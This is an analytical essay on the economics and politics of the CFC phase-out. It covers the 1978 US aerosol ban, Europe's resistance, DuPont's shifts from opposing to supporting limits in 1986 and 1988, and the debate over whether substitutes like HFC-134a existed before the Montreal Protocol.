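The ban hurt marketers at first. A trade association told the FDA that most of the economic impact would fall on them, and the agency agreed. It expected shortages of pumps and other parts to cause many of the lost sales in the first two years. Once the shortages ended, a marketer could sell the same brand with a cheaper propellant. Firms that had already switched could also take customers from slower rivals. Pump makers and hydrocarbon suppliers gained new business.

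CFC producers had no comparable prospect. The most likely chemical substitutes for CFC propellants were HCFC-22 and HCFC-142b, and trade associations asked for a longer phase-out so that companies could use them. The FDA replied that neither was viable yet and that more time for toxicity tests would not guarantee a safe alternative. A producer's customers would have been using butane for years before it could have had a replacement ready.

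Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that the marketers who followed SC Johnson put as much as 25 percent of DuPont's CFC business at risk even before the ban. They estimate that the eventual loss to DuPont and the other American producers was about 20 percent of the global market. Production figures in EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) suggest the loss was at least that large. American output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 peaked at 376 million kilograms in 1974, and 56 percent of it, or 211 million kilograms, went into sprays. A 95 percent loss of that use would be about 200 million kilograms, roughly a quarter of the 812 million that the reporting companies in the non-communist world made that year.

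The lost volume also made the remaining business less profitable. Real prices stayed flat for more than a decade, although the FDA had predicted that chemical companies would make up for their losses by charging refrigeration and other customers more. The producers now had more capacity than they could use, so a buyer who disliked one company's price could go to another with an idle plant. DuPont had to give its largest customers substantial discounts. It cut manufacturing costs, but not by enough to restore its margins.

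### Why most of Europe refused

European producers such as Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for sprays. A few European governments, including those of Sweden, Norway and Belgium, banned this use, and the Netherlands required a warning label. The European Economic Community as a whole settled for a 30 percent cut in spray use from the 1976 level, codes of practice to reduce leaks, and a promise not to add production capacity, which would not limit output until existing plants were full.

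Part of the disagreement was about urgency. Government officials from 13 leading producing and consuming countries met in April 1977 and agreed that ozone depletion was a serious issue, but the FDA acknowledged that countries differed over whether they needed to act early. The evidence still consisted of model calculations, and a government that wanted to wait could cite the American Academy's advice.

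Commercial interest probably mattered at least as much. EPA's figures imply that about 60 percent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 made outside the United States in 1974 went into sprays, so a ban would have cost European producers at least as large a share of their sales as it cost American producers. European governments were also under less pressure from shoppers, especially in Britain and Italy, where people were buying more sprays each year. In the United States, much of the market had already disappeared by the time of the ban.

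### Did world output recover?

By the mid-1980s, growth in other uses had roughly made up for the loss of American sprays for all CFCs together, but not for the two main CFCs. Most accounts say that other uses had made up for the loss, and Maxwell and Briscoe write that growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than offset it.

World production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 stayed fairly level from 1974 into the early 1980s, as declining use in aerosol sprays offset growth in other uses. Production then began to rise, but in the latest year covered by EPA's 1988 analysis, the companies that reported their output made 703 million kilograms, still 13 percent below the 1974 peak.

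CFC-113 made up most of that gap. Electronics plants used it to clean circuit boards, and in the mid-1980s the United States, the European Community and Japan accounted for about 157 million kilograms a year, though that total may double-count some trade. EPA gives no figure for 1974, but all solvents together made up only 5 percent of American fluorocarbon production in 1972, so most of the 157 million must have been growth. With CFC-113 included, world output was probably close to its earlier level and rising.

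The American market did not recover in the same way. Americans used about 212 million kilograms of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1985, compared with the 376 million that American companies produced in 1974. Between those years, use outside sprays grew by only about 36 million kilograms, less than a fifth of the fall in spray use. EPA's own earlier figures don't support the statement in its 1993 rule that American CFC use had passed its pre-1974 level by 1985. Even with 73 million kilograms of CFC-113 added, the 1985 total is only 285 million.

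American producers had therefore lost ground to foreign competitors. The United States made about 46 percent of the world's CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1974, and by 1985 it accounted for 29 percent of the world's CFC consumption.

Even after the ban, Americans used more CFC-11 and CFC-12 per person in 1985 (0.91 kilograms) than people in the European Community (0.81 kilograms), where CFC sprays remained legal in most countries. The agencies had intended to deal with the other uses next. They held public meetings on refrigeration, foams and solvents in October 1977 and February 1978, and EPA expected to decide in 1979 whether to control them. It did not issue a final rule limiting them until August 1988, when it carried out the Montreal Protocol.

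## Why did DuPont oppose limits until 1986 and then support them?

DuPont changed its position in two steps. In September 1986 it supported a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. US regulators seemed likely to act alone if there was no treaty, and a limit that also bound European producers suited DuPont better than one that applied only in the US. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, nine days after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. DuPont also expected to earn more from replacements than from the two main CFCs. But it had identified possible replacements by 1980 and still opposed limits until 1986.

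### The 1975 pledge

Soon after Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis, DuPont began promising to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful. *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism* (2019) dates the first public promise to 1974. In April 1975, Clark Coffman of DuPont's Freon division told Nevada legislators considering a ban on aerosol cans that the company would withdraw its products if studies showed that they harmed ozone (Nevada Assembly, *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes*, 1975).

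The best-known version appeared in a *New York Times* advertisement on 30 June 1975, quoted in *Du Pont*, a hostile Greenpeace case study. DuPont said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed that they caused a health hazard by depleting ozone. This test was harder to meet than Coffman's because it required evidence connecting CFCs to ozone loss and ozone loss to illness. DuPont did not say who would judge that evidence.

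Coffman asked Nevada to wait for research that would be finished by the end of 1977. DuPont made much the same request in Washington and, with other chemical companies, put $3 million to $5 million into academic studies. By late 1977 the models were predicting larger ozone losses than before, but DuPont kept producing CFCs. In 1979 it argued that nobody had detected ozone depletion and that every estimate rested on uncertain projections. This was a fair description of the evidence, but waiting to detect a loss meant accepting a larger one later.

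Greenpeace also quotes DuPont's chairman calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale" in a trade magazine in July 1975, about two weeks after the advertisement. If the quotation is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with Maxwell and Briscoe's description of Irving Shapiro as a chairman who preferred bargaining to resistance. But they also write that DuPont supported broad environmental laws while resisting specific rules against its own products.

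### The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy

In 1980, after a National Academy of Sciences report predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16 percent, EPA proposed to limit the remaining uses of CFCs and eventually to ban them. DuPont responded by helping to organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade association of CFC producers and the industries that bought from them. This gave DuPont a better case in Washington. Few Americans had jobs producing fluorocarbons, but the Alliance also represented companies that made refrigerators, air conditioners and electronics.

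Richard Barnett, the Alliance's chairman in 1986, ran a division of the air-conditioner maker York. In EPA Journal's *Our Fragile Atmosphere* (1986), he recalled that the members originally wanted more research, an international approach, and amendments to the Clean Air Act that would give EPA clearer guidance on when to regulate. They also wanted to prevent American rules that would "injure U.S. industry to the benefit of our international competition". The 1978 spray ban had already hurt the CFC producers in this way.

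The Alliance cited large economic figures, as DuPont had in 1975. Barnett wrote that more than $28 billion a year in goods and services depended on CFCs "to a varying extent". Like DuPont's total, this figure was little help in estimating what a limit would cost.

In 1980 the Alliance asked for at least three to five years of further research. This was the industry's second request for a delay, and it was longer than the first.

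### Why the pressure faded

Predictions of ozone loss soon fell, which favored DuPont's position. A chemical industry assessment from October 1981, published by UNEP, reported that revised chemistry had within a single year cut the predicted long-run loss from about 10 percent to about 6 percent. The Academy's reports of 1982 and 1983 lowered the figure to between 2 and 4 percent. These estimates were for the eventual loss if emissions stayed level, which seemed a reasonable assumption at the time because world CFC output was still below its 1974 peak.

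The public had lost interest once CFCs disappeared from most American sprays, and the Reagan administration had little sympathy for new rules. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the industry no longer needed the Alliance to hold off regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on replacements because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were available.

In early 1985, US officials preparing for the Vienna conference did not expect it to adopt limits on CFCs. According to the U.S. Department of State, one under secretary questioned whether it was wise to negotiate them at all "in view of recent scientific evidence", though the EPA still wanted them. DuPont's case for waiting was therefore stronger in 1983 than in 1979, and some government officials shared its doubts.

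### Output starts to grow again

The May 1985 report of the ozone hole revived public alarm, although scientists disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or a natural process had caused the hole. In the spring of 1986, environmental groups called for immediate cuts in CFCs. David Doniger of NRDC warned of an emergency that would make Chernobyl "look like a trash fire at the county dump". Lee Thomas, the head of EPA, said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere.

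DuPont's scientists were more concerned about the production figures. World CFC output was growing again, and the company expected it to rise by several percent a year indefinitely. In June 1986, Joe Steed, the Freon division's environmental manager, and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist, began calculating what that growth would do to the ozone layer. They found significant losses in almost every scenario they tested.

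This result came from models and assumptions that resembled those in a 1985 report by the World Meteorological Organization, and it did not require new chemistry. The main difference from DuPont's earlier thinking was that output was no longer flat. Output triples in 37 years if it grows 3 percent a year, and in 23 years if it grows 5 percent. According to DuPont, all the models predicted significant ozone depletion if emissions reached three to five times their 1986 level.

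Steed and McFarland's assessment recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior management agreed. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, believed strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted first.

### What DuPont supported in September 1986

DuPont let the Alliance announce its position first, so that DuPont's customers would be publicly committed before DuPont was. On 16 September 1986 the Alliance said that governments should consider "a reasonable global limit on the future rate of growth" of production capacity for fully halogenated CFCs, the long-lived kind that contain no hydrogen. This was a small concession, because capacity could have kept growing and producers with idle plants could have raised their output without building anything.

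DuPont's own statement went further. Joseph Glas, director of the Freon division, sent it out with a letter dated 26 September. He wrote that it would now be "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" while research continued, and that DuPont supported a protocol to the Vienna Convention to do so.

Glas explained the change by revisiting the company's reasons for waiting. DuPont had believed that ozone would change only slowly, that scientists would settle the main questions fairly soon, and that world CFC output was not growing. It still held the first belief, but output had returned to its mid-1970s level, and Glas now thought the main questions could take decades to answer. Waiting for answers could therefore allow decades of growth in output.

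The statement gave no figure or date for the limit. It did not commit DuPont to selling less, because users could reduce emissions by fixing leaks and recovering old refrigerant. Glas insisted that current emissions posed no immediate hazard and cited 20 years of measurements that showed no persistent change in global ozone. The statement did not mention the Antarctic hole, although *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, 1986) reported that a company spokesman had mentioned the drop in ozone at the South Pole.

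Glas said that EPA should negotiate with producers, users and environmental groups, and that any further American rules should be consistent with international agreements. In practice, American rules could then be no stricter than the treaty.

Glas also wrote that replacements could be on sale in volume in about five years with the right incentives. This gave EPA and environmental groups an argument for moving faster, and they pressed for a complete phase-out within a decade. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years. It eventually supported the Montreal Protocol, which required a cut of about half by the end of the century. But it still said publicly that the science justified a limit, not an immediate reduction. In 1987 the company told Congress there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation".

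### From refusal to phase-out in March 1988

The scientific case against CFCs became much stronger just after governments signed the Protocol. Research aircraft flying over Antarctica detected chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine reacts with ozone. By October 1987 the expedition had concluded that chlorine chemicals were the main cause of the ozone hole, and a scientific conference confirmed this in November, according to NJIT, but DuPont did not change its position.

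In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused in a letter dated 4 March. He repeated the 1975 pledge, but wrote that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" and that nobody had measured how much CFCs contributed to any observed change in ozone.

The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists who had reviewed ozone measurements from around the world, published its findings on 15 March. It found that the ozone layer had thinned by 1.7 to 3 percent over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 percent in winter. Models had predicted losses mainly in the future and had not predicted winter losses this large. The layer was now thinning above Europe and North America as well as Antarctica.

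McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. As soon as the report was public, McFarland and Steed told the director of the Freon division that restoring the stratosphere would require ending almost all CFC production. Senior management accepted their advice in less than a week, and DuPont announced the phase-out on 24 March, twenty days after Heckert's letter.

The announcement committed DuPont to less than the headlines implied. The Los Angeles Times article *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* noted that the company had given no timetable, while makers of foam food containers were promising to switch by the end of that year. Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, later described the aim as an "orderly transition" by the turn of the century. The pledge covered only fully halogenated CFCs, so DuPont could keep selling HCFC-22. To replace its main refrigerants, the company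 was relying on a compound that still needed at least five years of safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

Competitors were not very surprised. Mike Harris of ICI, the British producer, said it had been clear for some time that fully halogenated CFCs would eventually disappear. DuPont's customers were more worried, because they owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that would need CFCs for years.

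### Did new science change DuPont's mind?

DuPont said it had followed the science. Heckert later said the company had not hesitated once hard evidence appeared. Dwight Bedsole, another DuPont official, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision.

The dates in March 1988 support this account better than any other. Heckert refused, the panel reported, and DuPont reversed itself, all within twenty days. The US Senate also approved the Protocol that month, but DuPont had already endorsed the treaty, so the vote is unlikely to have caused the reversal. DuPont again responded quickly in 1991, when United Nations scientists found that ozone loss was advancing faster than expected. It moved its deadline for CFCs up to 1996, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. By then, however, it was preparing to sell replacements and had a commercial reason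 to get its customers to switch sooner.

DuPont's response to the 1987 evidence fits this explanation less well. If the company had been waiting only for proof, it should have reacted to the Antarctic findings, which tied chlorine directly to the ozone hole. The panel also didn't quite supply the proof Heckert had asked for in his letter of 4 March. It measured how much ozone had been lost, but the northern losses were still unexplained, and nobody could yet say how much of them CFCs had caused. DuPont accepted this weaker proof on 24 March.

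DuPont may have changed its position partly because dismissing the panel's findings would have been embarrassing. Heckert had just restated the company's pledge in writing, and a DuPont scientist had served on the panel. Public credit also mattered, because the company's vice-president for external affairs, whom Maxwell and Briscoe name only as Malloy, argued that other producers would announce their withdrawal first if DuPont did not.

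Bedsole's testimony is also weaker than it sounds, because managers may have had no need to discuss the finances that week. Maxwell and Briscoe believe they had already worked through them. In their view, DuPont effectively chose replacements in 1986, and the panel only sped up a transition already under way. They may be right that DuPont was already moving toward replacements, but it had wanted the transition to take 20 to 30 years, and in 1988 it accepted about 12.

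New science explains less of DuPont's 1986 reversal. The company changed its position 16 months after the ozone hole was reported and did not mention the hole in its statement. Steed and McFarland's calculations fit the timing and gave DuPont a sincere reason to want a limit on growth, but they do not explain why it was so particular about who should set that limit.

### The threat of American rules

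The prospect of American regulation explains that better. NRDC had sued EPA, and a court-approved settlement required EPA to propose a decision on further CFC rules by 1 May 1987 and make a final one by 1 November. The threshold for action was low, because the Clean Air Act required EPA to regulate if it could reasonably expect a substance to affect the stratosphere in a way that endangered public health or welfare. A sympathetic White House could no longer let the matter drop, as it had in the early 1980s.

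In June 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a treaty with prompt cuts of at least half. Bills in both houses would have gone further, cutting American use by up to 95 percent whatever other countries did. In *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987), Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, called unilateral controls "the worst possible outcome" for American industry and consumers. He was using the threat of such controls to win support for a strong treaty, so he had a reason to stress it. But in June the Domestic Policy Council, several of whose members wanted a weaker treaty, gave President Reagan a similar warning. It said that without firm commitments from other countries, Congress and the courts might require American cuts that would put American businesses at a disadvantage.

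These papers date from after DuPont's first change of position, and they record what officials thought was good for industry. The best evidence about DuPont itself is that Steed believed in 1986 that strict domestic rules were coming, and that Glas asked for American rules to follow the treaty. DuPont had fought and defeated the limits that EPA proposed on its own initiative in 1980, but in 1986 EPA was under a court order, and simple opposition was much less likely to work.

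A treaty might not have taken effect in time to help DuPont, either. By December 1986, only six to eight countries had ratified the Vienna Convention. In *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* (1987), the U.S. Department of Commerce asked whether any protocol could take effect in time to match EPA's regulations.

The threat was smaller by March 1988. In December 1987 EPA had proposed the cut that the Protocol required, which would reduce CFC production to half of its 1986 level by 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. Lee Thomas first called for a complete phase-out in September 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). DuPont had therefore gone beyond EPA's public position six months before EPA changed it. But its officials expected the panel's findings to bring the deadlines forward, so they may have been anticipating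 rules that nobody had yet proposed.

### European competitors

DuPont had learned from the spray ban that American rules could put it at a disadvantage when Europe did not adopt them. Its 1986 statement referred to "significant trade and economic equity questions", and Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's support for the Protocol depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage from it.

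The American government took up this concern and sought restrictions on CFC-related imports from countries that stayed outside the treaty. Shortly before the Montreal conference, it also asked for a rule that would have kept the treaty from taking effect until every producing country approved it. The administration said this would protect American firms from unfair competition, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987).

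Rivalry with Europe explains why DuPont wanted any limit to be worldwide, but not why it wanted one at all. American and European producers had also competed on equal terms when CFCs were not limited, except in aerosol sprays. A treaty became attractive to DuPont only when the likely alternative was an American rule, so this explanation depends on the previous one.

The treaty also did not make up for the damage done to American producers in 1978. Some agencies wanted the United States to receive credit for the CFCs it had already removed from sprays, but other countries had rejected the idea, and Reagan decided not to pursue it. Because the cuts started from 1986 levels, European producers could meet them by giving up sprays, which were easy to replace, while American producers had to cut uses that were harder to replace. The treaty therefore served DuPont poorly if its main aim was to get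 even with Europe.

European producers did not welcome DuPont's reversal, suspecting that the company had made a breakthrough in replacements and wanted regulation to create a market for them. They reluctantly accepted the idea of a worldwide limit, but only at a level that allowed some growth. In March 1988 DuPont announced its phase-out without waiting for the European producers, which is hard to explain if its aim was to bind rivals.

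### Profit from more expensive replacements

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the European suspicion was partly right. DuPont had no finished replacement in 1986, but its managers understood that a limit on CFCs could turn a poor business into a better one.

CFC-11 and CFC-12 were commodities and had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. Each replacement required complex engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in new facilities, which would keep small producers out. DuPont expected to sell the replacements in smaller quantities as specialty chemicals, with fewer competitors and wider margins.

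Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont projected that substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. The Los Angeles Times article *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reports a lower DuPont estimate, of two to five times, at the time of the Montreal conference. At twice the price, a producer could lose half of its volume and keep the same revenue, and at five times it could lose four-fifths. Profit would depend on how much more the substitutes cost to make. Customers could afford such increases because the refrigerant made up little of a refrigerator's price.

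Greenpeace quotes Glas as saying that when governments were about to regulate away 70 percent of a $3 billion market, there was "a tremendous market potential". The quotation is undated, and Glas was assuming that regulation was already on the way. It shows that DuPont saw an opportunity in regulation, but not that the opportunity came before the decision to support limits.

The profit explanation is plausible but not well documented. Maxwell and Briscoe relied partly on interviews with DuPont officials, who were looking back on a decision the company had since become proud of. Their paper includes a graph of CFC prices but no profit figures for the Freon division. But they did not just repeat what the officials told them, since their conclusion is less flattering than the company's claim that it simply followed the science.

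Not all of DuPont's CFCs earned low profits, so supporting limits also put good earnings at risk. Maxwell and Briscoe describe sales of CFC-113 to the electronics industry as the most profitable part of the company's remaining CFC business. DuPont hoped to replace that solvent with another of its own, but electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards.

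Expiring patents cannot explain why DuPont acted in 1986. CFCs were more than fifty years old by then, and an American patent lasted 17 years, so patents on the original compounds had run out decades earlier. That could help explain why CFC-11 and CFC-12 earned so little, but not the timing of DuPont's decision. Some observers have still suggested that DuPont wanted to replace CFCs because its patents were expiring. Mostafa Tolba, who led UNEP during the negotiations, said in 1990 that the industry had supported the Protocol because patents no longer protected CFCs and the new compounds would be more profitable. DuPont officials, who had an obvious reason to deny this, told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence.

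Profit doesn't explain the timing by itself either. *DuPont's Choice* (2026), an INSEAD case study, asks why DuPont did not turn to science, innovation and cooperation with governments in the early 1970s. But 1980 is a more revealing comparison, because by then CFC-11 and CFC-12 were already earning little and DuPont had published a list of possible replacements. EPA, however, was proposing limits only for the United States. Foreign manufacturers could have kept using cheap CFCs while DuPont's American customers paid several times as much for replacements. DuPont could expect a worldwide market for these expensive replacements only if other governments restricted CFCs too. That had become a realistic prospect in 1986, with treaty negotiations about to resume.

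## Did a viable substitute exist when DuPont changed its position?

DuPont did not have a working replacement for its main refrigerant when it endorsed limits in September 1986. It knew that a compound called HFC-134a would probably work, and it had patented a way to make it. But it had no factory, no results from long-term safety tests, and no customers whose equipment could run on the new gas. It sold its first HFC refrigerants in 1991.

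The popular account leaves out most of what a chemical company has to do between finding a molecule and selling it. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), for example, describes DuPont as calling alternatives technically impossible for years, then announcing shortly after the Montreal Protocol that it had developed workable ones.

### From molecule to product

A new refrigerant has to pass through roughly six stages:

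1. Chemists know of a molecule with suitable properties.
2. Someone has a process for making it, usually patented.
3. The compound passes toxicity tests, first for brief exposure and eventually for a lifetime of it.
4. Manufacturers adapt their compressors, seals and lubricants.
5. A full-size plant is running.
6. Customers will pay the price.

Companies can work on several stages of development at once. GAO's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditing office, includes a schedule from EPA and DuPont that spreads development over about six years. The lifetime toxicity tests alone take several years, and companies normally wait for the results before deciding whether to sell the chemical.

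### The first research program, 1976 to 1981

HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine, was the leading candidate to replace CFC-12 in refrigerators and car air conditioners.

Candidate substitutes were easy to identify. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, told Grist, an environmental news site, that any competent chemist in 1974 could have listed a couple of dozen plausible ones. DuPont picked out HFC-134a in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. Imperial Chemical Industries (1982) also patented a process in Canada, based on a British application from May 1977, for making the same compound with hydrogen and a palladium catalyst. A process patent covers only one way of making a chemical, so DuPont's patent did not give it control of HFC-134a.

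DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. That was a serious effort, but DuPont spread the money over several candidates, and the total was only about half of what it had told the federal task force one finished product would cost.

In 1979 DuPont reported, in Parson's paraphrase, that the alternatives to CFCs were possible in principle, but that every one had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much, and needed ten years of research. The threat of broad American regulation soon faded, and by about 1981 DuPont and its competitors had stopped work on them.

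### The second program, 1986 to 1991

DuPont revived its research in 1986, before the treaty. Parson says that when EPA held a workshop on alternatives that summer, DuPont repeated what it had said in 1979 because it had learned nothing new since. This time environmental groups and EPA officials stressed the hopeful part of the message, that some of the alternatives could probably succeed with several years of work and a higher price.

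In its September statement, DuPont estimated that substitutes would take five years, half the time it had given in 1979. If Parson is right about the idle years, DuPont shortened its estimate because it now assumed that regulation or the market would make the work worth paying for, not because it had discovered anything. Nobody could have made that assumption in 1979.

Safety was the largest unknown. In March 1987, EPA's toxicologists found little or no data on the short-term effects of six candidates, including HFC-134a. The producers may have had unpublished results, because an expert committee that EPA convened that spring later reported that HFC-134a had completed its short-term exposure tests. Good early results did not guarantee that a compound would prove safe. In January 1987, DuPont told Congress that it had rejected three other compounds as too toxic, including HCFC-133a, which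 had caused tumors in rats. A fourth candidate showed signs of safety problems by May.

In January 1988, more than a dozen chemical companies agreed to share the cost of testing HFC-134a and HCFC-123. They expected the tests to take five to seven years. EPA's *1,1,1,2-Tetrafluoroethane* (1995), which assessed the risks of long-term inhalation of HFC-134a, first appeared in August 1995, about four years after DuPont began selling HFC refrigerants.

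DuPont was also still working on how to make the compound. *Gas-Phase Fluorination Process* (Manzer, 1992) describes an "improved process" that DuPont first applied to patent in the United States in February 1988, a month before it promised to give up CFCs. The raw material was HCFC-133a, one of the compounds DuPont had rejected as a product. A year later DuPont filed another application, *Process for Manufacture of 1,1,1,2-Tetrafluoroethane* (Gumprecht).

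By then the company was spending heavily on alternatives. It committed more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, which together exceeded its spending on the whole effort of the late 1970s, before adjusting for inflation. Die Kälte & Klimatechnik (2000), a German refrigeration journal, reports that DuPont's management had decided to continue regardless of cost. Among its rivals, ICI was putting about $83 million into the search, and Allied-Signal planned to spend over $250 million in ten years.

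Competition shortened the schedule. In 1988 the trade press did not expect HFC-134a on a commercial scale before 1993. A year later, Falkner reports, DuPont said it would start commercial production by the end of 1990, a few months ahead of ICI. To do this, it had to build plants before the long-term toxicity tests were finished, and it risked losing its investment in them if the tests went badly. American law allowed this because HFC-134a was already on EPA's list of existing chemicals and needed no safety review before it went on sale.

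Equipment took longer. HFC-134a does not mix well with the mineral oil that lubricated CFC-12 compressors, so it needed new lubricants. DuPont showed a machine running on HFC-134a at a London exhibition in 1990, but in 1992 its technical center in Geneva was still testing which materials the refrigerant would damage.

One chemical substitute, HCFC-22, was already on the market, which is why many American makers of foam food containers could promise in 1988 to drop CFCs within the year. It was a viable substitute for them, but not for most refrigeration, where it required different machines. ICI also refused to sell it for personal sprays after some adverse toxicity results.

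### What would a substitute cost?

Estimates of the price of substitutes ranged from two to ten times that of CFCs. The lowest, "twice or more", came from DuPont in 1979. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) reports that manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs when they stopped their research around 1981. DuPont gave the same range at the time of the Montreal conference in 1987. The lack of change between 1981 and 1987 is consistent with almost nobody doing research in those years.

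Maxwell and Briscoe's figure of five to ten times, from a 1997 study, is the outlier. It refers to the price DuPont hoped to charge, including profit, while the 1979 and 1981 estimates seem to refer to cost, which could explain part of the gap. No company had run a full-size plant when it made any of these estimates, so all of them were guesses, and companies opposed to regulation had a reason to guess high.

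People sometimes confuse these figures with an even larger one. In 1983 the economists Michael Shapiro and Ellen Warhit estimated that holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500 to 1,000 percent. That estimate is for the price of CFCs under a cap, not the cost of making a substitute. But it shows why the last of the six stages depended on the law. A 500 percent increase would make CFCs six times as expensive, so a substitute costing five times the old CFC price would be cheaper than CFCs under a cap, but hardly anyone would buy it without one.

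Economists call the resulting research *induced innovation*. John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when something a firm needs becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it or replace it. A credible rule can have the same effect before the price rises, because firms expect the price to rise.

### Parson and Pielke

In 2011, Parson and Roger Pielke Jr., who writes about science and environmental policy, argued about whether the substitute or the rule came first. The ozone case had become an example in the debate over climate policy. If substitutes had made the Montreal Protocol possible, governments might do better to develop clean energy before trying to limit emissions.

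Parson argued that the advances proving the alternatives viable "all came after, not before" governments decided to cut CFCs by half. He described many small advances, beginning in early 1988, each for a particular chemical in a particular use. He said American producers complained loudly throughout the negotiations that they had agreed to a freeze at most and that the alternatives were unproven. A company with a finished substitute to sell would have had little reason to complain about a deep cut.

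He also thought he knew where the idea of a secret breakthrough had come from. A 1993 journal article repeated a claim from ICI executives that DuPont had a hidden substitute and that the American government had pushed the treaty through to help DuPont. ICI was DuPont's competitor and had opposed strong limits, so its executives were poor sources on DuPont's research.

Pielke replied in *The Technological Egg and Regulatory Chicken* (2011) that Parson had greatly overstated the case. DuPont had identified HFC-134a in 1976, patented a process in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives just before and after the treaty. In 1988 the head of its Freon division spoke of "a billion-pound market out there". In Pielke's view, DuPont supported regulation mainly because it saw this opportunity, which existed only because of the substitutes.

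Pielke added that if Parson were right, the industry had gone from nothing in 1986 to viable products within three years. Replacing CFCs would then have been technologically trivial, and the case would hold even fewer lessons for climate policy.

This last argument rests on a misreading of Parson, who had described the 1970s research in some detail. The second program was quick partly because the first had already narrowed down the molecules and found ways to make them. Pielke is right that this work mattered. Without it, DuPont could hardly have offered alternatives in five years, and EPA would have had less to cite when it argued for a treaty.

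His evidence for a substitute in 1986 is weaker. The process patent belongs to the second of the six stages. The remark about a billion-pound market came after the treaty, when DuPont knew governments would restrict the competing product. The 20 patents may also be mostly from after 1986. ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants* says DuPont researchers had filed 20 patents for HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989, and these may be largely the same ones.

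The two men disagreed less than it seemed. In Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, Pielke accepted that the threat of regulation had helped motivate the search for alternatives. He also quoted the political scientist Karen Litfin, who described a chicken-and-egg problem in which there could be no substitutes without regulation, but many people thought regulation was impossible without at least the promise of substitutes. DuPont had that promise in 1986. Pielke (2012) went further, writing that "innovation preceded a treaty". The molecule and the process did exist before the treaty, but the product did not.

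### Dugoua's patent study

Eugenie Dugoua, an economist at the London School of Economics, used patent data to test the dispute. If substitutes were ready before the 1987 treaty, most of the inventing should have happened before then, but if the treaty prompted the inventing, patents should rise afterward.

Dugoua searched about 2.6 million American patents for the names, including obscure ones, of 14 molecules that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, and found 3,270 patents that mentioned at least one. The patents are counted by application date, which is closer to the time of the research than the grant date.

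A simple count could mislead, because patenting in general might have been rising. Dugoua therefore compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, chemicals that industry uses in similar ways but that have no connection with ozone. The first method, called difference-in-differences, used the 28 pollutants whose patent counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. It measures the effect as

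(substitutes after 1987 − substitutes before) − (pollutants after 1987 − pollutants before).

The result was about 21 extra patents a year for each substitute between 1988 and 1992, an increase of almost 400 percent over the pre-treaty average of 5.4.

Dugoua points out that this method counts many inventions more than once, because about 40 percent of the patents mention more than one of the molecules. The second method, called synthetic control, counts each patent once. It compares the substitutes with a blend of pollutants, weighted so that its patent count matches that of the substitutes up to 1985. By this safer estimate, there were 84 extra patents a year in all, an increase of about 135 percent. Scientific articles about the substitutes rose by roughly 180 percent on the same method.

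The change is clearest for HFC-134a, which appeared in about one patent application a year before 1987 and about 30 a year from 1987 to 1990. Patents on lubricants, which the new refrigerants needed, also became important only after 1987.

Dugoua then checked whether companies had been hiding a breakthrough. A company with a secret invention would have wanted to patent it before a competitor did, as soon as the treaty made it valuable. Applications should therefore have jumped in the months after September 1987, but they rose gradually. Secrets would also have been hard to keep, because producers had to test their compounds with customers. DuPont and Allied do seem to have had a head start, since both applied within weeks of the treaty for patents that later inventors cited often, but most of their applications came after 1989.

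The study is good evidence that no substitute was finished in 1986, but weaker evidence that the treaty itself caused the surge. The increase becomes statistically significant only in 1989, after the Ozone Trends Panel had reported and DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs. DuPont had also restarted its research in 1986, and research takes time to turn into patents. Comparing with the pollutants can't separate these causes, because neither the treaty nor the new ozone science affected the pollutants. Dugoua did check whether consumers were responsible and found that patents also rose sharply for substitutes used only in industry, which shoppers would never see.

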